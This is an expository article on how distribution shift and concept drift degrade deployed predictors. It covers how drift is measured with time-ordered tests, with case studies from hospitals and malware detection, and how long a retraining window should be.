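# How distribution shift and concept drift degrade deployed predictors, and the trade-off between robustness and fast adaptation

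## What changes after deployment, and why it causes errors

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictive model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It affects almost every deployed model. Spammers change their wording, a factory replaces a worn sensor, or a lender begins to attract younger customers, and a model that did well in testing starts to make more mistakes even though the model itself hasn't changed. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied the problem under many names, most commonly *dataset shift* and *concept drift*. Some of their remedies aim to produce predictors that a change will barely affect, and others aim to produce predictors that adapt quickly after a change.

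A predictor is a function f that takes an input X, such as the details on a loan application, and returns a guess f(X) at a label Y, such as whether the borrower will default. Training picks f with the help of past cases that come with both X and Y. Behind those cases stands a joint distribution P(X,Y), the frequency of every combination of input and label. The one that produced the training cases is the training distribution. The expected error of f, or its risk, is how often f guesses wrongly over a whole distribution:

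R(f) = Σ P(x) · P(Y ≠ f(x) | X = x)

where the sum runs over all inputs x. (A forecast of a quantity can miss by a little or a lot, and there the average loss takes the place of the frequency of mistakes.)

Training makes R(f) small under the training distribution but does not guarantee a small R(f) under any other. A frozen model is a predictor that nobody updates after deployment. Because its f stays fixed, its expected error can change for only two reasons. Some inputs may become more or less common, which changes the weights P(x), or the same input may come with different labels, which changes the error rate at that x.

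Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the frequency of each label among cases with a given input, and P(X|Y) the frequency of each input among cases with a given label. Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, a study of software that predicts pupils' answers, start from this identity and sort shifts by the factor that changes:

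- Covariate shift: the inputs change in frequency, P(X), while P(Y|X) stays the same. Writers on concept drift often call this *virtual drift*.
- Label shift: the labels change in frequency, P(Y), while P(X|Y) stays the same. An older name is *prior probability shift*.
- Concept drift: P(Y|X) itself changes over time, so that the same input calls for a different prediction. *Real drift* and *concept shift* are other names for it.

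Which split suits a task depends partly on the direction of causation. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, reserve the term covariate shift for tasks where the inputs cause the label, as when a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift for tasks where the label causes the inputs, as when a disease causes symptoms. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, doubt that this restriction is very useful, because real tasks usually have some inputs of each sort and many learning methods use only the correlations. Their objection seems fair, but a causal story is often the best reason to expect one factor to stay fixed while the other changes.

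### Covariate shift

Suppose a lender's model misjudges 5% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones. When 90% of applicants are salaried, its total error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. If the lender then advertises to freelancers and half of applicants are self-employed, the total error rises to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%. The error nearly doubles even though the model's error rate within each group and the default risk of any given application stay the same.

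Whether retraining would help depends on what causes the 20%. If the form holds too little information about self-employed incomes, no model will do better. If the model had seen too few self-employed applicants to learn from, the new ones supply the missing examples. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that a fixed model's error can change while the best available model stays the same, and that the best available model can change while the fixed model's error stays the same.

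In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey argues that a correct model of P(Y|X) remains valid under covariate shift. He gives the example of a public smoking ban, which changes how much people smoke but not the risk of lung cancer for a person with given smoking habits.

A change in P(X) alone can still call for a new model if the current one only approximates the true relation. For example, when a straight line is fitted to a curved relation, the best line depends on where the inputs fall. Hinder and colleagues prove that for decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, which can fit very irregular relations, there is always a single model that does well both before and after an input-only change. For linear regression and support vector machines there may be no such model, and whoever runs the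 system may then have to discard old data.

An input shift can also be harmless. If the lender's model had been equally accurate on both groups, a change in the mix would not have affected its overall error. Even with the model's unequal accuracy, a move from half and half back to nine in ten would have lowered the error. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, found harmless shifts while testing a monitor for tabular foundation models, networks that learn from millions of synthetic tables and then predict on a new table without further training. In four of their datasets, the inputs had clearly shifted, but accuracy did not fall by more than the threshold the team had set for harm.

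### Label shift

A screening test catches 90% of people who have a disease and wrongly flags 5% of those who do not. Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where 20% have the disease, the test flags 180 of the 200 who are ill and 40 of the 800 who are healthy. Its precision, the share of positive results that are correct, is 180 out of 220, or 82%.

Now the same test is used in a population where only 2% of people are ill. Of a thousand people, 20 are ill and 18 of them test positive, as do 49 of the 980 healthy people. Precision has fallen to 18 out of 67, or 27%, even though the test's error rates among ill people and among healthy people have not changed.

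Whether a shift looks harmful can depend on the error measure. In the clinic the test made 60 mistakes per thousand people (20 missed cases and 40 false alarms). In the new population it makes only 51, even though nearly three in four alarms are false. A rule that flagged nobody would now be wrong just 2% of the time, so the best rule by total error has changed. That rule would be a poor choice for screening, though, because a missed illness does more harm than a false alarm.

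Label shift is comparatively easy to repair. Because P(X|Y) has not moved, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities from the old ones:

new P(y|x) ∝ old P(y|x) × new P(y) / old P(y)

Once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, a positive result means a 27% chance of illness instead of 82%. The formula also shows that label shift changes P(Y|X), so it is strictly a kind of concept drift. It has its own name because one correction factor per class accounts for the whole change.

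A change in one of these factors generally changes others. Webb and colleagues give the example of a firm with two products, each half of its output and each defective 10% of the time. The firm improves one product and halves its defect rate. This directly changes only P(Y|X), but P(Y) and P(X|Y) change as a result. The overall defect rate falls from 10% to 7.5%, and the improved product's share of all defects falls from a half to a third.

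### Concept drift

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates concept drift with a reader of property news. While she is looking for an apartment, articles on dwelling houses are relevant to her and articles on holiday homes are not. After she buys a house and starts to plan a holiday, the reverse is true, because her interests have changed even though the articles have not.

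A filter that sorts articles into relevant and irrelevant for a reader might have a 5% error rate on every kind of article. If she changes her mind about what is relevant, and this reverses the correct label on 15% of articles, the filter is still wrong 5% of the time on the other 85%. On the reversed articles, the labels it used to get right are now wrong, so its error rate there rises to 95%. Its overall error rate becomes 0.85 × 5% + 0.15 × 95% = 18.5%.

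An update can help here because the new labels are as predictable as the old ones were, so a filter that learned them could return to 5%. Training on old examples does little harm under covariate shift, but here it causes errors wherever the labels have reversed. Webb and colleagues call a change confined to part of the inputs *subconcept drift*. Their example is a stream of financial records in which a new form of fraud appears while the familiar forms continue unchanged. In such cases, most of the old model is still worth keeping.

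Authors use "concept drift" in both a wide and a narrow sense. Gama and colleagues define it as any change in the joint distribution between two points in time, but devote most of their survey to "real" drift, the change in P(Y|X). Webb and colleagues use the wide sense throughout. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues, use a narrow sense, in which P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. The survey *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists seven names for a change in P(Y|X), including "population drift", which Moreno-Torres and colleagues record as another name for covariate shift. A claim that a method "handles concept drift" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distribution changed in the tests.

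### Patterns in time

The same change can arrive in different ways. The usual list has four patterns, and Gama and colleagues supply an example for each.

- Sudden: an engineer replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration, and every reading after that moment follows the new relation.
- Gradual: old and new alternate for a while, and the new comes to predominate. The reader of property news keeps going back to her earlier interest before she drops it.
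- Incremental: the relation passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out.
- Recurring: an earlier relation comes back, as in fashion.

Gradual and incremental drift are the pair that people mix up. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) puts the difference well: in gradual drift both concepts stay fixed and distinct throughout the transition, and only the chance of meeting each one changes. (Webb and colleagues call this *probabilistic* drift and use "gradual" for any progression by small steps.)

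A frozen model's error curve does not show whether drift is gradual or incremental, but the distinction affects how much retraining can help. If the news filter's drift is gradual, then at the halfway point the reader holds her old interest half the time and her new one the other half, and the frozen filter's error averages 11.75%. If the drift is incremental, with the reversed share of articles growing steadily from nothing to 15%, then 7.5% of articles have reversed by the halfway point and the error is again 11.75%. In the incremental case, a filter that learned the current labels could get back to 5%. In the gradual case it could not, because the contested articles are relevant to her only about half the time, and any single rule will be wrong on about 50% of them unless something in the input reveals which interest she holds at the time.

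*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) measures the speed of a transition by the number of samples that pass before the new concept is established. Webb and colleagues separate the magnitude of a drift, which is the distance between the distributions at its start and end, from its path length, which is the total distance covered on the way. A distribution that changes and then returns close to its starting point has a long path length but a small magnitude. They also describe *blip drift*, in which a new concept holds very briefly and then vanishes. Their example is the Cyber Monday sale, when an online shop's figures differ from those of almost every other day in the year.

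### What unlabelled inputs can show

True labels often come late or never. A lender learns about a default months after the decision, and a clinic may never follow up with patients who test negative. So it matters which shifts can be detected from the inputs alone.

Covariate shift is by definition detectable from unlabelled inputs, given enough data. Label shift usually is too, because the inputs as a whole are a mixture of the inputs typical of each label, and the mixture changes with the label proportions. In the screening example, the share of positive results drops from 22% to 6.7%. If the test still catches 90% of the ill and flags 5% of the healthy, the share of ill people can be calculated without labels as (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 2%. Concept drift with a constant P(X) cannot be detected from unlabelled inputs. The reader's news stream is the same before and after she buys the house,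 so even a million unlabelled articles would not reveal the change. For this reason, the methods in Gama and colleagues' survey typically rely on feedback about past predictions.

The calculation for the screening test rests on an assumption that the inputs cannot confirm. Tasche (2023) points out that unlabelled data cannot distinguish between joint distributions with the same input distribution, so estimating the new label frequencies is an ill-posed problem without further restrictions on the joint distribution. If the drop to 6.7% positives came from covariate shift instead, each test result would still mean what it meant in the clinic. A positive result would then be right 82% of the time rather than 27%, and nearly 8% of the population would be ill rather than 2%. Both explanations fit the same 67 positives per thousand, so choosing between them requires labels or outside knowledge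 of what changed.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that inputs can shift because the population has changed or because the software that prepares the model's features has broken. A broken feature needs repair, and retraining the model on its output would make little sense. They also observe that teams commonly track inputs because they lack labels, although detecting a shift does not reveal how it affects the model. Newer work on drift alarms therefore focuses on harmful shifts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), for instance, counts a shift as harmful when the model's risk rises too far above its level under normal conditions, regardless of the distance between the distributions.

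### Real shifts mix the kinds

Moreno-Torres and colleagues recognized that P(X) and P(Y|X) can change together, but set such shifts aside as rarer than the pure kinds and too hard to solve at the time. Later evidence goes against the claim that they are rarer, at least for tabular data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models on census and traffic data from one place or period, tested them on another, and split each loss of accuracy into a part due to changes in P(X) and a part due to changes in P(Y|X). A model of public health coverage trained on data from Nebraska lost 16.5 points of accuracy in Louisiana, with 62% of the loss due to changes in P(Y|X). A model of road accidents trained on data from California lost 21.6 points in Oregon, with 60% due to changes in P(Y|X). In 87% of the 169 pairs of places where accuracy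 fell by more than 8 points, changes in P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the loss.

Almost all of those comparisons are between places. In the study's one prominent comparison across time, the health coverage model lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and only 13% of that loss came from changes in P(Y|X). The study is therefore weak evidence that concept drift is the main problem for a model that stays in one place.

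Liu and colleagues also show that the kind of shift depends on which variables the data include. Their income model lost 10.3 points when it moved from California to Puerto Rico, nearly all because P(Y|X) changed. When they added a census variable for ability to speak English, the loss shrank to 2.1 points. Much of the apparent change in the relation between people's characteristics and their income was a change in the distribution of English ability, which the original inputs left out. Better inputs can therefore turn some concept drift into covariate shift.

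In data from ordinary use, several things tend to change at once. Over the five school years that Lee and colleagues examined, the share of correct answers fell from 72.8% to 66.0% and the number of pupils in the records fell from about 228,000 to 51,000, so both the labels and the population changed. If a model trained on the first year does worse on the last, we cannot tell from that alone how much of the drop comes from a change in how pupils learn and how much from a change in which pupils use the software.

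### Robustness and adaptation

Operators can prepare a predictor for these changes through robustness or adaptation. Robustness is how little accuracy the predictor loses under a shift before any update. Adaptation is any change to the predictor in response to data that arrive after deployment. Its speed is the number of examples, or the amount of time, the predictor needs to regain a stated accuracy after a shift. A news filter that loses two points of accuracy when the reader changes her mind is robust to that change. One that loses thirteen points and regains them within fifty articles adapts fast. The first filter will make fewer mistakes over a short period, but the second may make fewer in total over a long enough one.

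There are reasons to expect robustness and fast adaptation to conflict. Gama and colleagues ask that a predictor be "adaptive to changes, but robust to noise", but when a surprising example first arrives, nothing shows whether it reflects a change or noise. A sales model that learned the pattern of Cyber Monday within hours would predict well that afternoon and badly on Tuesday. Protecting a model against shift can also remove information. Forecasters often rescale each stretch of recent data by its own average and spread so that, for example, a general rise in electricity use does not cause errors. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) points out that the level and scale this step removes may themselves help to predict what comes next. Liu and colleagues suggest that when P(Y|X) differs between two settings, a model may have to do worse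 in one to do well in the other.

A predictor can in principle be both robust and quick to adapt, because robustness concerns accuracy before the first update and adaptation speed concerns the recovery afterwards. The central question is whether, in practice, making a predictor less sensitive to change also makes it slower to learn the changes it needs to follow.

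## Measuring how fast an unchanged predictor loses accuracy

A researcher can measure how robust a predictor is over time by freezing it and scoring it on data from successively later periods. Several details of this procedure can hide a loss of accuracy or make one appear where there is none.

### Splitting the data by date

The standard test in machine learning shuffles all available examples, trains a model on most of them and tests it on the rest. If the examples run from 2015 to 2025, the shuffled training set includes some from 2025, so the model is tested only on periods it has already learned from. Measuring decay requires a cutoff date, with all training examples before it and all test examples after it.

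Time-ordered and shuffled splits can give very different results. In *AndroTruth* (2025), which presents a collection of malicious Android apps, classifiers that had to name an app's malware family did far worse on later apps than in a shuffled test, even though the same families appeared before and after the cutoff. *TESSERACT* (2024) argues more broadly that tests that ignore time order or use an unrealistic share of malware hide how well a malware classifier really performs.

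Medical studies usually report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)*, a model of antibiotic resistance reached 0.924 in cross-validation on data from 2020 to 2023 but only 0.586 on cases from 2024. But the 2024 test had just 60 cases, and the share of resistant infections had fallen by half, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable.

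### The drift matrix

Testing with a single cutoff date gives only one estimate of accuracy loss, which may depend on the date chosen. Wild-Time, a collection of dated datasets that Yao, Choi and colleagues published in 2022, drew attention to time-ordered testing. It compares a model's accuracy on its training period with its average accuracy on later periods. For example, it splits a dataset of American high-school portraits at 1970. On a task of sorting scientific papers by subject, performance fell by roughly 20% under a split by date. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) reports that neither methods designed for robustness across settings nor those designed for continual updating closed much of that gap.

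Holzinger and Colletti use many cutoffs instead of one. They divide the timeline into periods and, for each period i, train a separate model on all the data up to its end. They then test every model on every period and enter the results in a matrix, where M(i,j) is the performance in period j of the model trained through period i. For periods inside the training span, they score a model only on the 30% of examples that they had held back from training. Three numbers summarise the matrix:

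- The in-distribution score is the average of the diagonal entries M(i,i), where each model meets new examples from the last period it trained on.
- The future score is the average of all entries with j > i, where the test period comes after the cutoff.
- The decay is the in-distribution score minus the future score. For an error measure, where lower is better, the subtraction runs the other way, so a positive decay always means a loss.

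Here is an invented matrix for four years, without the tests on earlier years, which none of the three scores uses:

| Trained through | Tested on 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 90% | 81% | 72% | 60% |
| 2022 | | 90% | 76% | 68% |
| 2023 | | | 80% | 72% |
| 2024 | | | | 80% |

The diagonal averages 85% and the six entries to its right average 71.5%, so the decay is 13.5 points.

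### Steadier models can be worse models

The longest-running dataset in *Drift Happens* is Yearbook, with 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013. The task is to classify each portrait as male or female. Holzinger and Colletti trained 12 networks from scratch. They also tested nine encoders that other groups had already trained on large image collections, and fitted only a small final layer to the portraits. These are five of the 21 results, with the in-distribution score worked out from the other two:

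| Model | In-distribution | Future | Decay (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 |
| Large residual network | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-S (pretrained) | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 |
| DINOv3-S (pretrained) | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 |
| Small multilayer perceptron | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 |

A convolutional network checks every part of an image for the same small patterns, while a multilayer perceptron treats the image as a plain list of pixels. The small perceptron lost about half as many points as the large convolutional network, but it was far less accurate throughout. The convolutional network is the better choice for later portraits, where it still averaged almost 17 points more. (The paper's text at one point gives 62.3% as the perceptron's starting accuracy, but the results table lists that figure as its average on future years, which implies a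 starting accuracy of about 69.4%.)

The perceptron also started closer to chance, which is about 50% on this task. It began 19.4 points above chance and lost 37% of that margin, while the convolutional network began 42.7 points above chance and lost 32% of its margin.

Holzinger and Colletti's explanation is that the features that best separate the classes within one period also go out of date fastest, as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. They mapped which pixels most affected each network's output. A convolutional network trained on data through 1970 relied on two small spots at the eyes, while a perceptron used the whole frame, including the background. The maps offer some support for the explanation, but Holzinger and Colletti did not isolate the cues that drifted. In most families, the smallest networks also lost less accuracy over time than the larger ones, so size may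 account for part of the difference.

The decay score can also be positive when nothing has drifted, because weak early models lower the future score much more than the in-distribution score. The model with the earliest cutoff contributes one entry to the in-distribution score but one for every later period to the future score. Suppose that nothing drifts, and that models trained through periods 1, 2 and 3 score 60%, 80% and 90% in every period because each had more data than the one before. The in-distribution score is 76.7%, the future score is (60 + 60 + 80) / 3 = 66.7%, and the decay is 10 points. Early models on Yearbook are weak too. Those trained only on portraits from 1905 averaged between 45% and 51% on later years, which is no better than guessing.

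Reading the matrix one row at a time avoids the uneven weighting. Among models trained through 1944, the convolutional networks lost 16.7 points on average and the pretrained encoders lost 21.4, the opposite of their order across the whole matrix. The paper's conclusion that pretrained encoders are steadier therefore does not hold at every cutoff.

Another remedy is to give every model the same amount of data. Lee and colleagues drew samples of 50,000 assignments from each of their five school years of pupils' answers. As the gap between training and test grew to four years, AUROC fell by roughly 0.03 for a classical model with about 2,000 parameters and by roughly 0.17 for a network with 12.4 million parameters, built on the attention mechanism that large language models also use.

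The link between early accuracy and fast decay is weaker in Holzinger and Colletti's two text datasets. On 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, models predicted the star rating and were scored by a squared error that gives each star level equal weight. Recurrent networks, which process a review word by word, fitted the training period closely, and their error then grew by up to 0.128. The error of simple networks that ignore word order grew by only 0.075 to 0.089. But a small transformer had nearly the lowest error on the training period (0.686) and the lowest on later reviews (0.776), an increase of only 0.090.

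When sorting scientific papers into seven subjects, almost every model started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and lost about 0.03. The pretrained encoders DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA lost the most and were also the least accurate at the start. DeBERTa-v3 had been the steadiest model on the Amazon reviews, so a model that decays slowly on one task won't necessarily do so on another.

### Separating old models from harder data

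Some Yearbook models did better on later data. The large convolutional network trained through 1978 scored 85.9% on portraits from that year and averaged 91.4% on the years that followed. Nobody had updated it, so the later portraits must have been easier for it to classify. Data can also become harder, which makes a falling accuracy curve exaggerate how outdated the model is.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, deal with this by comparing an old model with one trained on the test period itself. If A(t,τ) is the accuracy in period τ of a model trained at time t, the transfer ratio is

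g(t,τ) = A(t,τ) / A(τ,τ)

with a cap at 1 for cases where the old model beats the new one. In the invented matrix above, the 2021 model falls from 90% to 72% by 2023, a loss of 18 points. Yet even the model trained through 2023 manages only 80% in that year. Ten of the 18 points therefore reflect harder data, and the other eight reflect the age of the model. The transfer ratio is 72/80 = 0.90.

Two further measures build on this ratio. The stability horizon is the largest number of periods h after training at which the ratio still reaches a chosen threshold δ:

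SH(t) = max { h ≥ 0 : g(t,t+h) ≥ δ }

The 2021 model has ratios of 81/90 = 0.90, 72/80 = 0.90 and 60/80 = 0.75, so with δ = 0.9 its stability horizon is two years. The horizon is the last period with a ratio at or above the threshold, so a model could drop below the threshold in its second year, recover in its third and still have a horizon of three.

The temporal adaptation score is the old model's average accuracy over the next n periods divided by the average accuracy of the models trained in those periods. For the 2021 model, it is (81 + 72 + 60) / (90 + 80 + 80) = 0.85.

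Iovine and colleagues also define a drift horizon, the time until accumulated changes in a model's accuracy pass a set limit. This measure compares the model's accuracy with its own starting accuracy, so harder data alone can push the changes past the limit.

They applied these measures to several learning methods on Yearbook and on satellite images of land use. One method was about 99% accurate on portraits from around 1970 but only 77% accurate on later ones, with an adaptation score of about 90%. This implies models trained in the later years averaged about 86%. By that estimate, about 13 of the 22 percentage points were lost because the later portraits are harder, and the other nine because the model was old.

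The stability horizon for the satellite images used a lenient threshold of 0.6. Fine-tuning, which continues to train the same network on each new year's data, had an average horizon of 5.1 years. A pipeline that combined contrastive pretraining with a streaming classifier had a horizon of only 2.9 years, although the two methods were almost equally accurate on the training period (32.5% and 32.8%).

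A plain ratio flatters old models when guessing already does fairly well. On a balanced task with two classes, a useless model gets 50% and therefore has a transfer ratio of at least 0.5. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, correct for this in a study of suicide-risk models. Their "aging effect" is the old model's shortfall as a share of the new model's margin over chance:

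(AUROC of new model − AUROC of old model) / (AUROC of new model − 0.5)

If we subtract chance in the same way from the Yearbook figures for 1970, the score of 90% drops to about 76%.

A poor model can look good even on a corrected ratio. In Xiong and colleagues' study, a very cautious method designed for the worst case lost 5.2% after eight years, against 7.7% for their own method. But a freshly trained cautious model had an AUROC of 0.721 in its worst year, compared with 0.833 for theirs.

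A method that learns new data badly can also get a better ratio, because the older model's accuracy is divided by that of the model trained on the test period. If training through 2024 had given 66% accuracy in that year instead of 80%, the 2021 model's ratio would have risen from 0.75 to 0.91 without any improvement in its predictions. This may have happened with the satellite images. Synaptic Intelligence, a method that discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier data, had an adaptation score of 80.1%, compared with 75.9% for fine-tuning. But fine-tuning was slightly more accurate on both the training period (32.5% against 30.8%) and later years (27.1% against 26.8%).

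The name "adaptation score" is misleading because the score measures how well old learning transfers to later data. Each row of the matrix covers a model that nobody updates after its cutoff, and Iovine and colleagues give scores even to models trained on only a single year of data. Measuring how fast a predictor learns after a change requires testing it while it keeps learning.

Reading down a column of the matrix compares models of different ages on the same test data, so the difficulty is the same for all of them. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of Hong Kong public hospitals, trained one model on each admission year from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The 2017 model had an AUROC of 0.878, slightly below the best, 0.881, which came from the 2013 model. The 2008 model, trained on ten-year-old data,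 had an AUROC of 0.852, less than 0.03 below the best.

### Hospital admissions

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) replayed the records of 409,307 emergency visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia between July 2018 and June 2024. The model estimates a child's chance of needing a hospital bed from what staff know at triage, when a nurse first assesses the child. The study trained one version on the first year's records and never updated it, and retrained another every week.

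| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, frozen | 0.852 | 0.799 |
| AUROC, retrained weekly | 0.851 | 0.838 |
| Daily bed error, frozen | 2.73 | 10.6 |
| Daily bed error, retrained weekly | 2.47 | 1.78 |

Dividing the frozen model's 2024 score by the retrained version's gives a transfer ratio of 0.799/0.838 = 0.95, or 0.88 after subtracting 0.5 from both scores. The retrained version also lost 0.013 over the five years, so perhaps a quarter of the frozen model's loss of 0.053 reflects harder cases rather than the model's age.

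The bed error shows a much larger problem. Williams and colleagues calculated it by adding up the predicted probabilities for each day's patients and comparing the sum with the number of children the hospital admitted. In the first half of 2024 the hospital admitted about 38 children a day, so an average error of 10.6 beds is more than a quarter of daily admissions.

AUROC largely misses this failure because it depends only on the order of the predictions. If every probability is a third too low, the order stays the same but the hospital prepares too few beds. The frozen model did underestimate admissions after 2022, the year of Western Australia's first large COVID-19 wave.

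*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), by largely the same team, reports an even sharper contrast at another hospital in the region. A model trained on visits from 2016 and 2017 had an AUROC of 0.860 on those years and averaged 0.875 over the next six, but its bed error averaged 7.4 a day. A version retrained every six months reached an AUROC of 0.893 and had a bed error of 4.0. The unchanged model was falling behind the retrained one even though its own AUROC was higher than at the start.

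Some medical models decay less. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* followed a score fixed in 2015 through four later surveys, up to 2023. The score's AUROC started at 0.859 and stayed between 0.852 and 0.860. Its calibration was less stable. Actual attempts were 82.5% of the number predicted in 2017 and 102% in 2021.

### Android malware

Malware writers change their software to escape detection. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 for lack of data. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did, and discarded apps flagged by one to three.

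A malware detector built with LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees, was trained on apps from 2013 and 2014. The last month of each year was held back as an in-distribution test. The detector missed 1.7% of the malware in those months, 50.5% in 2016 and 2017, and an average of 64.1% from 2018 to 2025. False alarms fell from 2.7% of harmless apps to 1.3%, so the unchanged detector was failing to recognize new malware rather than making more errors of both kinds.

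Haque and colleagues' main measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of malware caught). It fell from 97.5% to 59.5% and then to 47.2%. Part of the later drop occurred because the team could find very little recent malware, not because the detector became worse at recognising malware. Their data contain 41,648 malicious apps from 2022, 794 from 2024 and 23 from 2025.

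A detector that catches 36% of malware and wrongly flags 1.3% of harmless apps has an F1 score of about 52% when half of all apps are malicious. With the same error rates, its score is about 34% at the 2024 share of malware and about 3% at the 2025 share. The share of malware missed is a safer measure of decay here, although the 2025 figure is based on very few apps. Performance also declined unevenly, with F1 falling sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovering from 2019 to 2022 and falling again in 2024.

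Time order matters when choosing the inputs as well as the examples. The detectors represent each app by the presence or absence of thousands of items, such as permissions and web addresses. Haque and colleagues used apps from every year to help choose these items, so the 2013–14 detectors' inputs depended partly on data from later years.

*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) removed this leak by choosing the items from 2013 apps alone. Its LightGBM detector, trained on 2013 apps, scored an F1 of 91.6% in 2014, 40.3% in 2016 and 2017, and 35.7% from 2018 to 2025. These scores are lower than in the earlier study, but removing the leak may not be the reason, since the detector also had one year of training data instead of two and a different selection of apps.

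The frozen detector's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.823, then rose slightly to 0.840. It therefore ranked apps about as well in the most distant period as in the middle one, even though its F1 score was lower. A fixed alarm threshold or a change in the share of malware can lower F1 without making the ranking worse.

Kamol and colleagues also tested a detector that received the correct labels of 400 new apps every month and retrained on them. With the same kind of inputs, its score still fell from 95.9 in 2014 to 87.0 in 2016 and 2017, and to 70.5 from 2018 onwards. The experiment does not show whether the later malware is harder to recognise or 400 labels a month are too few to keep up with it.

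## Choosing how much past data to learn from

Weekly retraining kept the Perth hospital model's bed forecasts accurate, while forecasts from the frozen version got worse. Anyone who retrains a model has to decide how far back the training data should go. A longer history averages out more chance variation but includes more examples from before the data changed. In *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Huang and Wang (2023) set weekly nurse numbers from counts of emergency visits in New York City between 2019 and 2023. Using data from more than six months back cost twice as much as using the previous week alone.

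### A running average under steady drift

The trade-off is easiest to see when the predictor is just the mean of the last r observations. Suppose each observation is a true mean plus independent noise with variance σ², and the true mean rises by δ at every step. Averaging r observations cuts the noise variance to σ²/r. But those observations are on average (r − 1)/2 steps old, so the estimate lags behind the current mean by δ(r − 1)/2. The expected squared error is the noise variance plus the square of the lag:

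error(r) = σ²/r + δ²(r − 1)²/4

Setting the derivative to zero gives r²(r − 1) = 2σ²/δ², so the best window is close to

r = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3)

With σ = 1, this comes to about 27 observations when δ = 0.01 and about 126 when δ = 0.001, so drift that is ten times slower justifies a window less than five times as long. The table gives the squared error of each window at each rate of drift.

| Window | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
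|---|---|---|
| 27 observations | 0.054 | 0.037 |
| 126 observations | 0.399 | 0.012 |

The window that is too long multiplies the error by about seven, and the one that is too short by about three. The overlong window increases the error more in this case because the lag term grows as r², while the noise term shrinks only as 1/r.

### Recovery from a jump

Now suppose the mean jumps once, by J, and is otherwise constant. After k new observations, a window of r still contains r − k from before the jump, so the estimate has a bias of J(1 − k/r) until k reaches r. The 27-observation window needs 25 new observations to bring the bias below a tenth of the jump, while the 126-observation window, which suits slow drift, needs 114.

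Which window has the lower total error depends on how often jumps happen. With σ = J = 1, the lag after one jump adds about 8.5 to the shorter window's summed squared error and 41.5 to the longer window's. In quiet periods, the longer window's squared error is lower by 0.037 − 0.008 = 0.029 per observation, so it takes about 1,130 quiet observations to offset its extra error from one jump.

The longer window is more robust to noise and very brief changes. One stray reading 10 units too high moves the 27-observation average by 0.37 and the 126-observation average by only 0.08. But the longer window is no more robust to the jump itself, since both estimates are wrong by the full J before any new observation arrives.

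### Statistical error and drift error

More complicated models face the same two costs. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, consider a sequence of T examples, each from its own distribution P₁, …, P_T, and look for a model that does well on the latest one, P_T. They start from a class of candidate models, and define the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in average loss that any candidate shows between them. The distance between the last r examples and P_T is then at most the sum of two parts:

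- The statistical error is the distance between the r examples and the average of the distributions that produced them. It arises because a sample is never a perfect picture of its source, and it shrinks as 1/√r.
- The drift error is the distance between that average distribution and P_T. It tends to grow with r.

For binary classifiers and a window of length r, the sum is of the order √(ν/r) + rΔ. Here Δ is a cap on how far the distribution moves in one step, and ν is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. The best window is of the order (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), the same cube root as for the running average, and the resulting error is of the order (νΔ)^(1/3). If only the cap on each step is known about the drift, no method can guarantee an error smaller by more than a constant factor.

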